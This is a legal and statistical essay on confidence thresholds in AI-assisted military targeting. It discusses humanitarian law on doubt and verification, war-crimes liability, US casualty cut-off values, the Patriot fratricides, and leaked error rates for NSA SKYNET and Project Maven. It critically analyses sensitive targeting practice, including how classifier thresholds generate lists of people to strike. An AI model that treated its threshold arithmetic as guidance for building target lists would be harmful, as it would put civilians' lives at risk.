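Defenders of the sliding scale draw an analogy with proportionality, the rule that forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. But proportionality covers incidental harm, which people suffer because they are near a military target, whereas a misidentified civilian is himself the target. The ban on attacking civilians has no exception for valuable objectives, and Article 50(1) does not mention military value. The analogy is therefore open to challenge on its most important point, although state practice and the ICRC's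 guidance support some dependence on context.

On a sliding scale, a single threshold for everybody may be lawful for a commander but unlawful for a guard.

### The threshold as a precaution

Wolf approaches the problem through the duty to verify. He examines the steps that come before a person reviews the output of decision-support software, while most lawyers who write about such software concentrate on the reviewer and ask how much time he has or how far he trusts the machine. In Wolf's account, an army decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, chooses a method for sorting people into targets and non-targets, chooses the features to sort them by, and then sorts them. If it does not know where a target is, it goes through similar steps to identify and locate him.

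He argues that the duty to verify covers all of this, because a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. In his hypothetical case, an army carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they hit a similar civilian factory instead. If the duty covered only the legal assessment of the factory, the army could lawfully give that order. NATO made this kind of error when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which it had mistaken for another building. A committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system". If commanders have a duty to set up an effective system, that duty seems to cover the system's confidence threshold too.

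An officer who set a threshold months before a strike might argue that Article 57(2) does not bind him, because it applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack" and he did neither. But Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations", which is a wider term than "attack". In *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) argues that this duty may oblige states to make sure that targeting data are accurate before and during operations, and developers to seek representative training data. If the duty covers the data, it presumably covers the threshold too.

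Wolf's distinction between legally determinative features and proxies explains why some errors are hard to catch. If a group's members are lawful targets because they transport munitions for it, software that detects them doing so relies on the fact that makes them targets, and it can err only by misreading what it detects. Software that relies on proxies can flag a civilian even when it detects those proxies correctly. According to media reports that Wolf cites, Israel's proxies included frequent changes of telephone and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. If a civilian did both, an analyst who checks only whether the records are accurate will have no reason to remove him.

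Wolf treats the choice of how close a match to require, or the "sufficient probability", as a precaution in itself. The commander has to compare the civilians a stricter requirement would spare with the targets it would miss. A precaution is feasible, and so compulsory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Wolf adds that this test differs from proportionality and that the two quantities need not balance in the same way. In the example where 99 of every 100 full matches are targets but half the real targets do not match fully, he does not say that an army must insist on a full match, but he also does not let it settle for 90 percent just because the longer list is useful.

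The comparison requires numbers, so Wolf lists measuring the error rate as the first possible precaution. As noted earlier, however, he confuses the share of flagged people who are civilians with the share of civilians who are flagged. He reasons that halving the errors does much good if two in ten flagged people are civilians and far less if one in 100 is. On a list of 10,000 names, halving would spare 1,000 people in the first case and 50 in the second. But if "one in 100" means 1 percent of 980,000 civilians, as it would under his own definition, the software wrongly flags 9,800 of them, and halving the errors would spare 4,900. A commander who confused the two rates could reject a legally required precaution as too burdensome.

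### Whether an accurate list removes doubt about a person

Suppose an army knows that 90 percent of the people on a list are fighters, and knows nothing else about them. Each person on the list then has a 10 percent chance of being a civilian. Whether the army may attack any of them depends on how much doubt the law allows.

Usually the army does know more about him, and then the list's average error rate can misstate his chance of being a civilian. One man on a list may have a 1 percent chance of being a civilian and another a 40 percent chance. As the earlier example of a million people showed, the names added by lowering the threshold are wrong more often than the list as a whole. A lawyer assessing doubt about one of the added men needs to know how likely people like him are to be civilians.

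Even the readings that favour commanders focus on the individual. Under the British manual, the relevant doubt is about "the status of the individual in question" once the commander has assessed the available information. The ICRC's study of customary law calls for a careful assessment of the particular situation and warns that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious". An army that attacked everyone on a list because the list had passed a test would not have made such an assessment.

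An officer who knows the error rate can honestly believe that each man on a long list is probably a fighter, while knowing that the list almost certainly includes civilians. If mistakes are independent of each other and occur in 10 percent of cases, a list of seven names is more likely than not to include a civilian. With 22 names the probability is 90 percent, and with 1,000 names the army can expect about 100 civilians.

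Defenders of statistical targeting can answer that all evidence about a person rests on generalisations. A soldier who shoots at a man in enemy uniform relies on the fact that nearly everyone who wears one is a soldier. As Wolf points out, proxies never give certainty. If the law barred an army from inferring anything about a person from people who resemble him, it would also have to bar reliance on uniforms.

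This answer shows that statistical evidence is not improper in itself, but a uniform is a much better proxy. Where all sides enforce the wearing of uniforms, Wolf considers the risk of error so small that an attacker can practically ignore it. A one-in-ten risk is too large to ignore. A soldier can also usually see his target, and may notice that the man is surrendering or carrying a stretcher. An analyst with a name on a screen can make a similar check by looking for an innocent explanation of the score, such as a job that involves calls to many people.

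Rosenzweig and Pacholska see no legal difference between a drone that attacks by itself after a facial match and an army unit that receives the same match and attacks at once, unless the unit has the option of corroborating the match. On this view, a known error rate of 10 percent is a reason to check each person, and the accuracy of the list is no substitute for that check. If an army has done every feasible check and a man still has a 10 percent chance of being a civilian, whether it may attack him depends on what "doubt" means in law, which is unresolved.

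### Human error, missing numbers and military cost

Soldiers and analysts make mistakes without software, and the law does not forbid war for that reason. Rosenzweig and Pacholska use human performance as a benchmark. They put human accuracy in recognising faces at 97.53 percent and suggest that if software does better, a further human check may be unnecessary, especially when time is short. Unlike soldiers, software is not affected by fatigue or the confusion of battle.

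Comparing the two methods is fair if they do the same job under the same conditions, and choosing the less error-prone method is one of Wolf's precautions. The figure of 97.53 percent, which Rosenzweig and Pacholska take from a 2017 trade report, measures how well people recognise faces, not how often intelligence officers correctly judge that someone belongs to an armed group. Rosenzweig and Pacholska also report that facial recognition can exceed 99 percent success with purpose-made photographs, but that its error rate can reach 20 percent or more with poor ones.

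An army can also act on a measured error rate. If it learns that one flagged person in ten is a civilian, it can ask whether another source or another hour of work would catch some of these errors. The duty to verify then requires these steps if they are feasible. On Wolf's account, measuring is itself compulsory when feasible, so an army that failed to measure would be in breach and could not use its ignorance as an excuse.

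Armies can also correctly point out that the law sets no maximum error rate, and Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public figure for the confidence that any military requires of facial recognition in battle. That does not make every error rate lawful. If the required certainty depends on the circumstances, a list compiled at headquarters over several weeks should meet a higher standard than a soldier's decision at a checkpoint. The British caveat about protecting troops gives little help to an officer who plans to bomb a man at home, unless waiting would put soldiers in danger. Andersin argues that armies should tolerate fewer false positives than police forces do, because a mistaken match does more harm in war. She illustrates the scale with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent in a population of 200,000, which would produce 200 false matches, not the 2,000 she gives.

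Armies have a stronger argument in the word "feasible", which states generally take to mean practicable in light of both humanitarian and military considerations. An army may therefore decline a check that would tie up too many analysts or let too many fighters escape. Wolf accepts this but adds in a footnote that an attack without the extra precaution must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality, so a state can't use the burden of a precaution to justify deliberately attacking civilians.

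Taking every feasible precaution therefore doesn't entitle an army to ignore the doubt that remains. An army with too few analysts to check a name may have done everything feasible under Article 57 and still not know whether the man is a civilian. If the doubt is serious enough to trigger Article 50(1), the army must not attack him. Rosenzweig and Pacholska similarly conclude that doubt about identity may require an army to call off an attack when the threat is not immediate and another opportunity is likely. An army that runs short of analysts should therefore attack fewer people rather than lower its standard of proof.

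An army also cannot treat its expected mistakes as collateral damage. If it bombs a fighter and kills his neighbour, it can weigh the neighbour's death against the advantage of killing the fighter, but if it bombs a civilian it mistook for a fighter, there is no advantage to weigh against his death or the deaths of his family. Uncertainty about identity therefore counts again in the proportionality assessment. If there is a 90 percent chance that a target is a fighter, the expected advantage of killing him is nine-tenths of what it would be if he were certainly a fighter, while the expected harm to his family is the same.

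### When errors make a method indiscriminate

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those using a method that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective and that therefore strikes military targets and civilians without distinction. Wolf thinks that using software with an extremely high error rate may breach this rule if reviewers do not correct the errors, but he gives no figure for that rate. Rosenzweig and Pacholska suggest that an army which relies on an unreliable system could breach a duty of care, and that a mistaken strike should then count as indiscriminate. They present this position as arguable and note that few court decisions deal with mistaken attacks.

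An army could respond that such a strike is directed, since it aims at a particular man in a particular house. On this argument, a mistake about who he was falls under the rules on doubt and verification, and the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies only to weapons and methods that nobody can aim.

That argument is stronger for a single strike than for a thousand. If most of the people a method selects are civilians, hitting the intended houses does little to protect them. The law covers methods as well as weapons, and a procedure for choosing whom to attack is naturally part of a method.

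It is harder to say when a method becomes indiscriminate. The share of civilians among those attacked is a better measure than the software's advantage over chance. In the earlier example of a town with 100 fighters among 10,000 people, just under half of those flagged were fighters, so a flagged person was about 48 times as likely to be a fighter as someone picked at random. If "without distinction" meant no better than chance, this software would pass easily, as would almost any working classifier. But Article 48 requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives, and an army that attacked everyone on the list would direct more than half its strikes at civilians.

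Wolf is also right to judge the software together with its reviewers. When reviewers caught 89 of the 99 mistakes in that town, 10 percent of the approved names were wrong, but when they caught only 10, half were wrong. The same threshold could be part of a defensible method in the first case and an indiscriminate one in the second, so lawyers cannot assess the threshold without evidence of how reliably reviewers catch mistakes.

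### Whether foreseen mistakes are a war crime

A state can violate these rules without anyone committing a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

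The defence would take the strikes one by one and argue that in each the officer believed he was attacking a fighter. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A 10 percent chance that a man is a civilian falls well short of knowing that he is one. ICC judges have generally read Article 30 as excluding recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

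A prosecutor would look at the list as a whole. Someone who orders attacks on 1,000 people, knowing that about 100 of them are civilians, is aware that civilians will be attacked in the ordinary course of events. He cannot name them, but a man who fires into a crowd cannot name his victims either. The gunman, however, aims at the people in the crowd, whereas the officer wants to hit only the fighters and would prefer a more accurate list. The case may therefore depend on whether the court treats each strike or the whole campaign as the relevant act, and on whether it regards a victim's civilian status as a foreseeable result or as a fact the accused must know.

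The Yugoslavia tribunal used a lower standard. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the trial chamber held that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, and that indiscriminate attacks may qualify as direct attacks on civilians. Under that standard, an officer who knew the error rate and skipped an easy check would be at greater risk of conviction. But the chamber also held that in cases of doubt the prosecution must show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim to be a combatant. That would be difficult to prove if the officer had a well-founded estimate of 90 percent that the victim was a combatant.

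Without further evidence, the ICC looks unlikely to convict an officer of intentionally attacking civilians if the tolerated misidentification rate was 10 percent. The case would be stronger if the officer knew that most of the identifications were wrong, or had seen signs that a particular man was a civilian and chose not to look further.

Convicting the person who set the threshold would be harder still, because he may never have seen a name or ordered a strike. He could be liable as a superior for crimes he failed to prevent, but only if his subordinates committed crimes, and each of them may have believed the software's output. Andersin notes that opaque software makes investigations harder, because investigators may be unable to trace why it recommended a particular person as a target. The state, however, can be responsible for a failure to verify targets without proof that any officer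 intended to kill a civilian.

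## Military documents and accident inquiries: limits set in advance before machine learning

Armed forces set limits on lethal force in advance long before they used machine learning to rate people. After 2001 the US military set how many civilian casualties a commander could accept without asking superiors, and how sure the commander had to be that a target was legitimate. In 2003 an American missile crew shot down a British aircraft because it matched criteria programmed into their computer beforehand. Documents and inquiries often, but not always, identify who was responsible for these limits.

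### The casualty cut-off value

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to the US armed forces, defines a "noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value". If planners expect a strike to cause casualties above this number, the command in charge must send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review, unless the rules of engagement delegate the decision. The cut-off therefore determines who has to approve a strike but does not itself forbid any.

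Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traced preset limits to a missed opportunity in an interview with Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone spotted the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. A lawyer at Central Command, which ran the war from Florida, stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were not civilians. Some months later, the command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. In Gersten's example, a commander with a limit of six who saw four people could then strike, and the lawyers would have to stand down. By his account, commanders wanted a preset number partly so that nobody could reopen the question during a strike.

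*U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003) reported that, at the start of the Iraq war in 2003, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, and that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, gave a different count in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007). He remembered about 300 targets above the limit, which the Air Force reduced to about 25 by changing bomb sizes, fuses and angles of attack. He said every target was eventually approved except two buildings that housed foreign journalists. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch, for its 2003 investigation of the air war, that the list had 24 to 28 such targets, that President Bush was briefed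 on them, and that US forces hit 20. The three counts may refer to different stages of planning, but in each, most requests succeeded.

The limit later varied by campaign. A former officer quoted in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) said it was as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq from 2007 and was nine in Afghanistan in 2010. In 2007 a NATO spokesman in Kabul told Salon that his forces had a policy of "zero tolerance" for civilian casualties in planned strikes, and that their standards were stricter than those of the separate American counterterrorism force fighting the same insurgents. He attributed the difference to their missions, since NATO's depended on the goodwill of Afghans.

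Six unnamed defence officials told Military Times that commanders in the air war against the Islamic State at first accepted civilian casualties only in very limited cases. From late 2015, they allowed up to 10 in several areas, depending on the time, the place and the value of the target. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last for a few hours. Defense Daily, by contrast, reports that the limit for most targets was zero until the end of 2016. Both accounts could be right if the areas with higher limits were exceptions.

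The power to approve these strikes also moved down the chain of command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the commander of the task force fighting the Islamic State, or his deputy, could now accept risks to civilians that previously only the head of Central Command could accept. In early 2016 the White House still had to approve the riskiest missions, Military Times reported. Another change in December 2016 allowed the task force commander to delegate some approvals, according to The Cipher Brief.

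The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had not found such values "either effective or useful".

### Whether the cut-off restrained anyone

Gersten's experience supports the Pentagon's view. When he needed a higher value during the war against the Islamic State, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for it. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. By his account, the limit only required him to make a phone call.

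A high approval rate does not prove that the limit had no effect, because planners may drop or change a strike to avoid asking for approval. If Garlasco is right, they changed more than 250 strikes for this reason before the 2003 invasion. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the cut-off to Defense Daily, saying it forced officers to discuss which casualties were acceptable before they entered a war. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians, but the article gives no figures. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a cut-off of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives groups like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

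How well the limit works also depends on the casualty estimate that planners compare with it. They multiply the affected area by its estimated population density and by a "casualty factor" of either 1 or 0.25, which depends partly on how far people are from the explosion. Suppose a building holds 60 people. With a factor of 1, the estimate is 60, and the strike would have gone to Rumsfeld under the 2003 limit, but a factor of 0.25 reduces the estimate to 15, so a lower commander could have approved it. Commanders or politicians choose the limit, but technical staff produce the tables used to make the estimate.

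These estimates can be badly wrong. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for military lawyers and officials, acknowledges that casualty estimation is "not an exact science". The method leaves out weapons that malfunction and people passing by. Garlasco recalled using old census figures in 2003. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul led to the deaths of more than 100 civilians in the building, partly because it set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, according to the Pentagon. A casualty limit could not protect these civilians because nobody had counted them. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know they were there and would have refused if he had.

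Casualty estimates, like classifier scores, need to be calibrated against actual outcomes. Garlasco said that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon compare the deaths it expected with those that occurred. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to measure how well a particular estimation tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and pointed to differences between predicted and actual harm.

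### Bystanders and mistaken targets

The cut-off value applies to people near a target and sets no limit on how often the target himself may be the wrong man. The 2009 briefing separates the two problems in a list of five questions. An officer first asks whether he can positively identify the object he wants to attack. He then checks for civilians within range of the weapon and considers whether a different weapon or method would spare them. Next, he estimates how many will be injured or killed. Finally, he judges whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded the identification question to reflect that it is not primarily the responsibility of the analyst who estimates casualties. The analyst's estimate can therefore be accurate even when the target has been misidentified.

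If an army tolerates both mistaken strikes on civilians and the deaths of bystanders, the two harms multiply. Suppose it carries out 100 strikes, each of which kills the targeted man and a fixed number of civilian bystanders. The table shows how many civilians die in the strikes where the targeted man is himself a civilian.

| Share of strikes aimed at the wrong man | No bystanders | 10 bystanders per strike | 30 bystanders per strike |
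|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 | 11 | 31 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 110 | 310 |

Deaths caused by misidentification are hard to see in the total. If 100 strikes each kill 10 bystanders and 10 percent of the targets are wrongly identified, 1,010 civilians die, compared with 1,000 if every target is right. The errors raise the civilian death toll by only 1 percent, but 110 of the civilians die in strikes that hit no fighter. For the same reason, nobody can judge the casualty allowances alleged in Gaza without also knowing how often targets were misidentified.

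The American attempt to kill Iraq's leaders in 2003 shows both kinds of harm. Human Rights Watch counted 50 such air strikes, none of which killed the intended person. The four strikes it investigated killed 42 civilians. US forces located some of the leaders by their satellite telephones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres, an area of about 31,400 square metres. They were also tracking telephones rather than people. A Pentagon source said that Central Command had not made adequate casualty estimates for all these strikes because it thought there was no time. The limit of 30 could do little to protect civilians in strikes that planners did not properly assess, and no casualty limit would have corrected the intelligence about where the leaders were.

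### How sure and how recent the information must be

The 2009 briefing attaches no percentage to the "reasonable certainty" that positive identification requires. The glossary of the 2015 instruction defines positive identification by technique, such as visual recognition or electronic identification, and specifies no degree of certainty. Officers who apply the standard must therefore judge for themselves how much certainty is enough. A threshold of 0.9 gives them a number, but they still have to find out what it means.

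Responsibility for the standard is divided. The 2015 instruction requires the combatant commands, which run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, to set the procedures and requirements for positive identification. These must fit the rules of engagement. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, describes those rules as guidance on the use of force from the President, the Secretary of Defense and subordinate commanders. Under the standing rules issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense approves the general rules, and commanders at all levels set rules for their own missions that comply with those of their superiors. Commanders, observers, weapons operators and intelligence analysts, among others, then share the duty to identify a particular target.

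US Army doctrine also uses "target selection standards", which resemble a classifier's threshold more closely. They set how accurate and how recent a report of an enemy unit's or weapon's location must be to count as a target. A report that falls short describes only a suspected target, which the unit must confirm before attacking. A standard for mortars might require a position accurate to within 100 metres and a report less than half an hour old. The targeting staff prepares the standards and the commander approves them with the rest of the targeting plan, so analysts can sort reports quickly without asking the commander about each one.

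These standards control errors of place and time, but a report can meet them and be wrong about who is there. They would still be useful for software that nominates people. If the planners of the 2003 leadership strikes had required a location accurate to a single building, they could not have relied on telephone coordinates alone. A score built from months of data might be accurate about a man's past but too old to justify attacking the house where he used to live.

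### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

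The system recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from an identification transponder. As the Tornado began its descent, it met these criteria, and a symbol on the screen of the system's crew indicated a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent a coded signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning to the pilot. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired.

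The board considered the criteria "very broad" because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. It said they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In targeting software terms, the target category was too wide for the place where the army used it. Coalition aircraft also flew thousands of missions over Iraq, so even a small false positive rate could produce many false alarms.

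The crew's training and rules made it hard for them to correct the mistake. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than on false alarms. The board concluded that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop them firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, repeated the criticism of both the criteria and the rules. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

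The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace and one set of identification codes. The crew launched the missile, though people sometimes take "autonomous" to mean that the weapon fired by itself, which Patriot can do in its automatic mode. FlightGlobal attributes the wrong classification to autonomous operation, whereas the British summary attributes it to the broad criteria and the silent transponder, and treats the missing equipment as a reason nobody noticed the error.

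The American investigation reached a milder conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it also examined whether the rules and criteria were sound. An inquiry that considers only whether the person who approved an attack followed procedure can clear that person without examining the settings.

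The Tornado shooting had causes other than the system's settings. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and a working transponder would have prevented the shooting despite the broad criteria. But the crew's decision added little protection, because they had only a minute to check a classification they had been trained to trust.

In April 2003 a Patriot missile also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), it killed the pilot, Nathan White, as he was returning to the USS Kitty Hawk. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces that article, lists the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. By that description, a person again approved the launch after the classification, but it does not show whether the criteria were at fault, as they were with the Tornado.

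### How a model's threshold differs

Defenders of targeting software can fairly say that armies have always worked within preset limits, and that a confidence threshold is another. The casualty cut-off value was a deliberate decision about how much civilian harm to accept, and senior officers and politicians took responsibility for it. If a preset limit took judgement away from the commander, this had already happened by 2003.

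The casualty cut-off was easier to understand than a confidence score. A general who approved a limit of 10 knew that he was accepting up to 10 expected casualties in a strike, but he cannot tell from a score of 0.7 how many civilians he is accepting unless somebody converts it into a number of wrong names. The public could not always see either kind of limit. By 2007 the American approval process was classified, and the later figures came largely from unnamed officials. Limits can also be obscure without any machine learning. Patriot's criteria were harder still to see because they were inside a computer and the crew's screen showed only the result, which was part of the reason the Tornado's crew died.

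Casualty limits and score thresholds differ less in how easily they can be changed than in what the change does. Officers could raise the casualty limit for a single city block for a few hours, which made it about as flexible as any software setting. A higher casualty limit lets a commander approve more strikes on targets that analysts have already found, while a lower score threshold creates new targets, possibly thousands at once. The casualty limit also came with a rule that anyone who wanted to exceed it had to ask a more senior person. A score threshold has no such rule built in, so unless an army adds one, an officer can lower it and get a longer list of targets without a superior's approval.

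Before machine learning, technical staff shaped lethal decisions by producing the casualty tables and programming Patriot's criteria, though the British summary does not name the office that did the programming. Commanders who used the casualty tables still set a number themselves and could be asked to defend it. The Patriot crew had no comparable control over the criteria, and their rules of engagement allowed them to act on the result. A commander who receives a list from a classifier is in a similar position to the Patriot crew if engineers chose the threshold.

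## Leaked and disclosed figures: SKYNET and Project Maven

Armed forces and intelligence agencies rarely publish error rates for software that helps find targets, but some figures on two American programmes have become public. SKYNET was a National Security Agency (NSA) project that searched Pakistani telephone records for al-Qaeda couriers, and a leaked presentation gives its error rates in tests. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven platform, began with software that picks out people and vehicles in drone video, and journalists have obtained some figures on that software's accuracy.

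### How SKYNET looked for couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides dated June 2012. The analysts knew of a few phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find other people who used phones in a similar way. They relied on metadata, such as where a phone connects to the network, and not on the content of calls. They did not trace who had called the known couriers, so a person could score highly without any contact with them.

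The software scored about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Selectors don't match people one to one, because one person can carry several phones and a family can share one. The analysts described phone use with 80 features. The couriers' phones tended to connect through more places than a typical Pakistani phone, presumably because couriers travel more.

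The analysts had only seven examples from known couriers, each a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card. They tested the software by hiding one pair, training it on the other six and checking how highly the hidden pair scored. They repeated this for each pair. For comparison, they drew 100,000 Pakistani selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

The analysts' first method scored each phone by its similarity to the average of the known couriers. With the threshold low enough to find half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the other phones using one set of features and 43 percent using another. Random guessing would have flagged 50 percent. The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. When set to find half the couriers, the random forest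 wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones.

To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took phone numbers from them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false positive rate fell to 0.008 percent. The analysts chose the miss rate used for both figures, writing that they could find couriers at very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

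### What the rates mean for 55 million phones

Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that 0.18 percent of 55 million is about 99,000 false positives. The lower rate gives 4,400. The share of wrong names on the list depends on the number of couriers, and there is no estimate of that number in the slides. The table shows an illustrative case in which 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers.

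| | False positive rate of 0.18 percent | False positive rate of 0.008 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Phones wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Couriers' phones found | 500 | 500 |
| False discovery rate | 99.5 percent | 90 percent |
| Couriers' phones needed for a false discovery rate of 10 percent | About 1.7 million | About 79,000 |

Even at the lower rate, Pakistan would have needed about 79,000 couriers' phones for the list to be as accurate as Lavender's reportedly was. The list with 4,400 wrong entries is worth having only if missing a courier is at least about nine times as bad as flagging someone who isn't one. For the longer list, it would have to be about 200 times as bad. An intelligence agency might accept either ratio if an analyst only looks further into each phone, though the owner still loses some privacy, but nobody could reasonably accept either ratio for a list of people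 to bomb.

The NSA's analysts also looked at the highest-scoring phones, where the results were better. Of the top 500, 21 were "tasked", meaning that the agency was already monitoring them. Random selection would have produced fewer than one. Six of the top 100 were tasked, 46 times the number expected by chance. This suggests that the scores contained real information, but the agency had not tasked the other 94, and its interest in a phone does not prove that the owner was a courier. The analysts wrote only that the result was "hopefully indicative" of good performance outside the test.

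The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to meet militants can have the same travel pattern as a courier. The slide also lists a number for him in the US government's database of suspected terrorists. An analyst who checked the score against that database would have found apparent confirmation, but the score and the database entry may both have reflected the contacts with militants that Zaidan's job required.

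### The criticism and the replies

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". ZME Science quotes him more fully. He objected that if the agency tested its model on the same records used to train it, the test would greatly overstate how well the model worked.

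The slides partly address this, because the analysts hid each known courier from the software before using it to look for that courier. They do not make clear whether training and testing used different random phones. If both used the same phones, the software had already learned that they were not couriers, and the real false positive rate would be higher.

The small number of couriers is a more certain weakness. A 50 percent miss rate puts the threshold near the middle of the seven couriers' scores, so one unusual courier could change the result considerably. The true miss rate could plausibly have been 20 or 80 percent. The lower false positive rate is also based on only about eight wrongly flagged phones out of 100,000. Since all seven pairs came from couriers for the same leadership, the software might have done worse on couriers who worked for another group.

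The analysts chose the phones in the extra training data partly for their travel patterns and then trained the software to recognise courier-like behaviour, so the new labels reflected what they already suspected. The extra data lowered the false positive rate more than twentyfold, but the software did slightly worse on another measure.

That measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking. It fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. A few high-ranked couriers can largely determine this average, so a figure of 1/10 does not necessarily mean that a typical courier ranked tenth. The average would also be about 1/10 if two of the seven couriers ranked second and fifth and the other five ranked around 10,000th.

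SC Magazine doubted that the algorithm had killed thousands of people. An expert it consulted considered random forests a good method but agreed that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and that the validation was inadequate. These flaws do not by themselves show that the algorithm caused any deaths.

The slides describe surveillance and do not mention strikes. Intelligence agencies often follow couriers to find the people they work for, which they could not do if they killed the courier. Privacy International puts the number of people killed by American drones in Pakistan at between 2,500 and 4,000, far below 99,000, so the United States cannot have attacked everyone above the 50 percent threshold. It might have used the top scores to help choose some targets, but no public evidence establishes this. Popular Science notes that the slides were several years old and that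 the agency could since have refined or abandoned the method.

### How accurate Maven's detections were

Unlike SKYNET, Maven's software flags objects in an image, such as a truck or a person. Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* is the main source on how well it did this in its early years.

A Lawfare review of the book recounts that special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them make some use of it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept, Manson also reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain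 conditions, and at times below 10 percent.

Another review, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Later models struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labeled images.

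These figures describe early versions of Maven and are weak evidence of what it can do now. They are also ambiguous. An accuracy of 30 percent could mean that the software found 30 of the 100 vehicles in a scene, a miss rate of 70 percent, or that 30 of the 100 objects it marked were vehicles, a false discovery rate of 70 percent. In the first case analysts overlook vehicles, and in the second they spend their time rejecting rocks and shadows. The Lawfare figure is of the second kind, but the others could be either.

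Both rates also depend on the threshold, so readers cannot tell from an accuracy figure published without it whether the software was poor or someone had set the threshold to minimize misses. It remains unclear who could change Maven's detection settings, and whether operators in the field could do so or had to ask a contractor.

*Rules of engagement* (Cullen, 2026), a third review of the book, discusses who is responsible for such choices. Manson argues that pointing to policy choices about acceptable targets and casualties shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use AI. Cullen replies that the two cannot be separated, because the settings on AI-supported weapons result from choices by both designers and users. This seems right for detection thresholds, since designers determine how well the software can tell a truck from a rock, and whoever sets the threshold decides how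 to use that ability.

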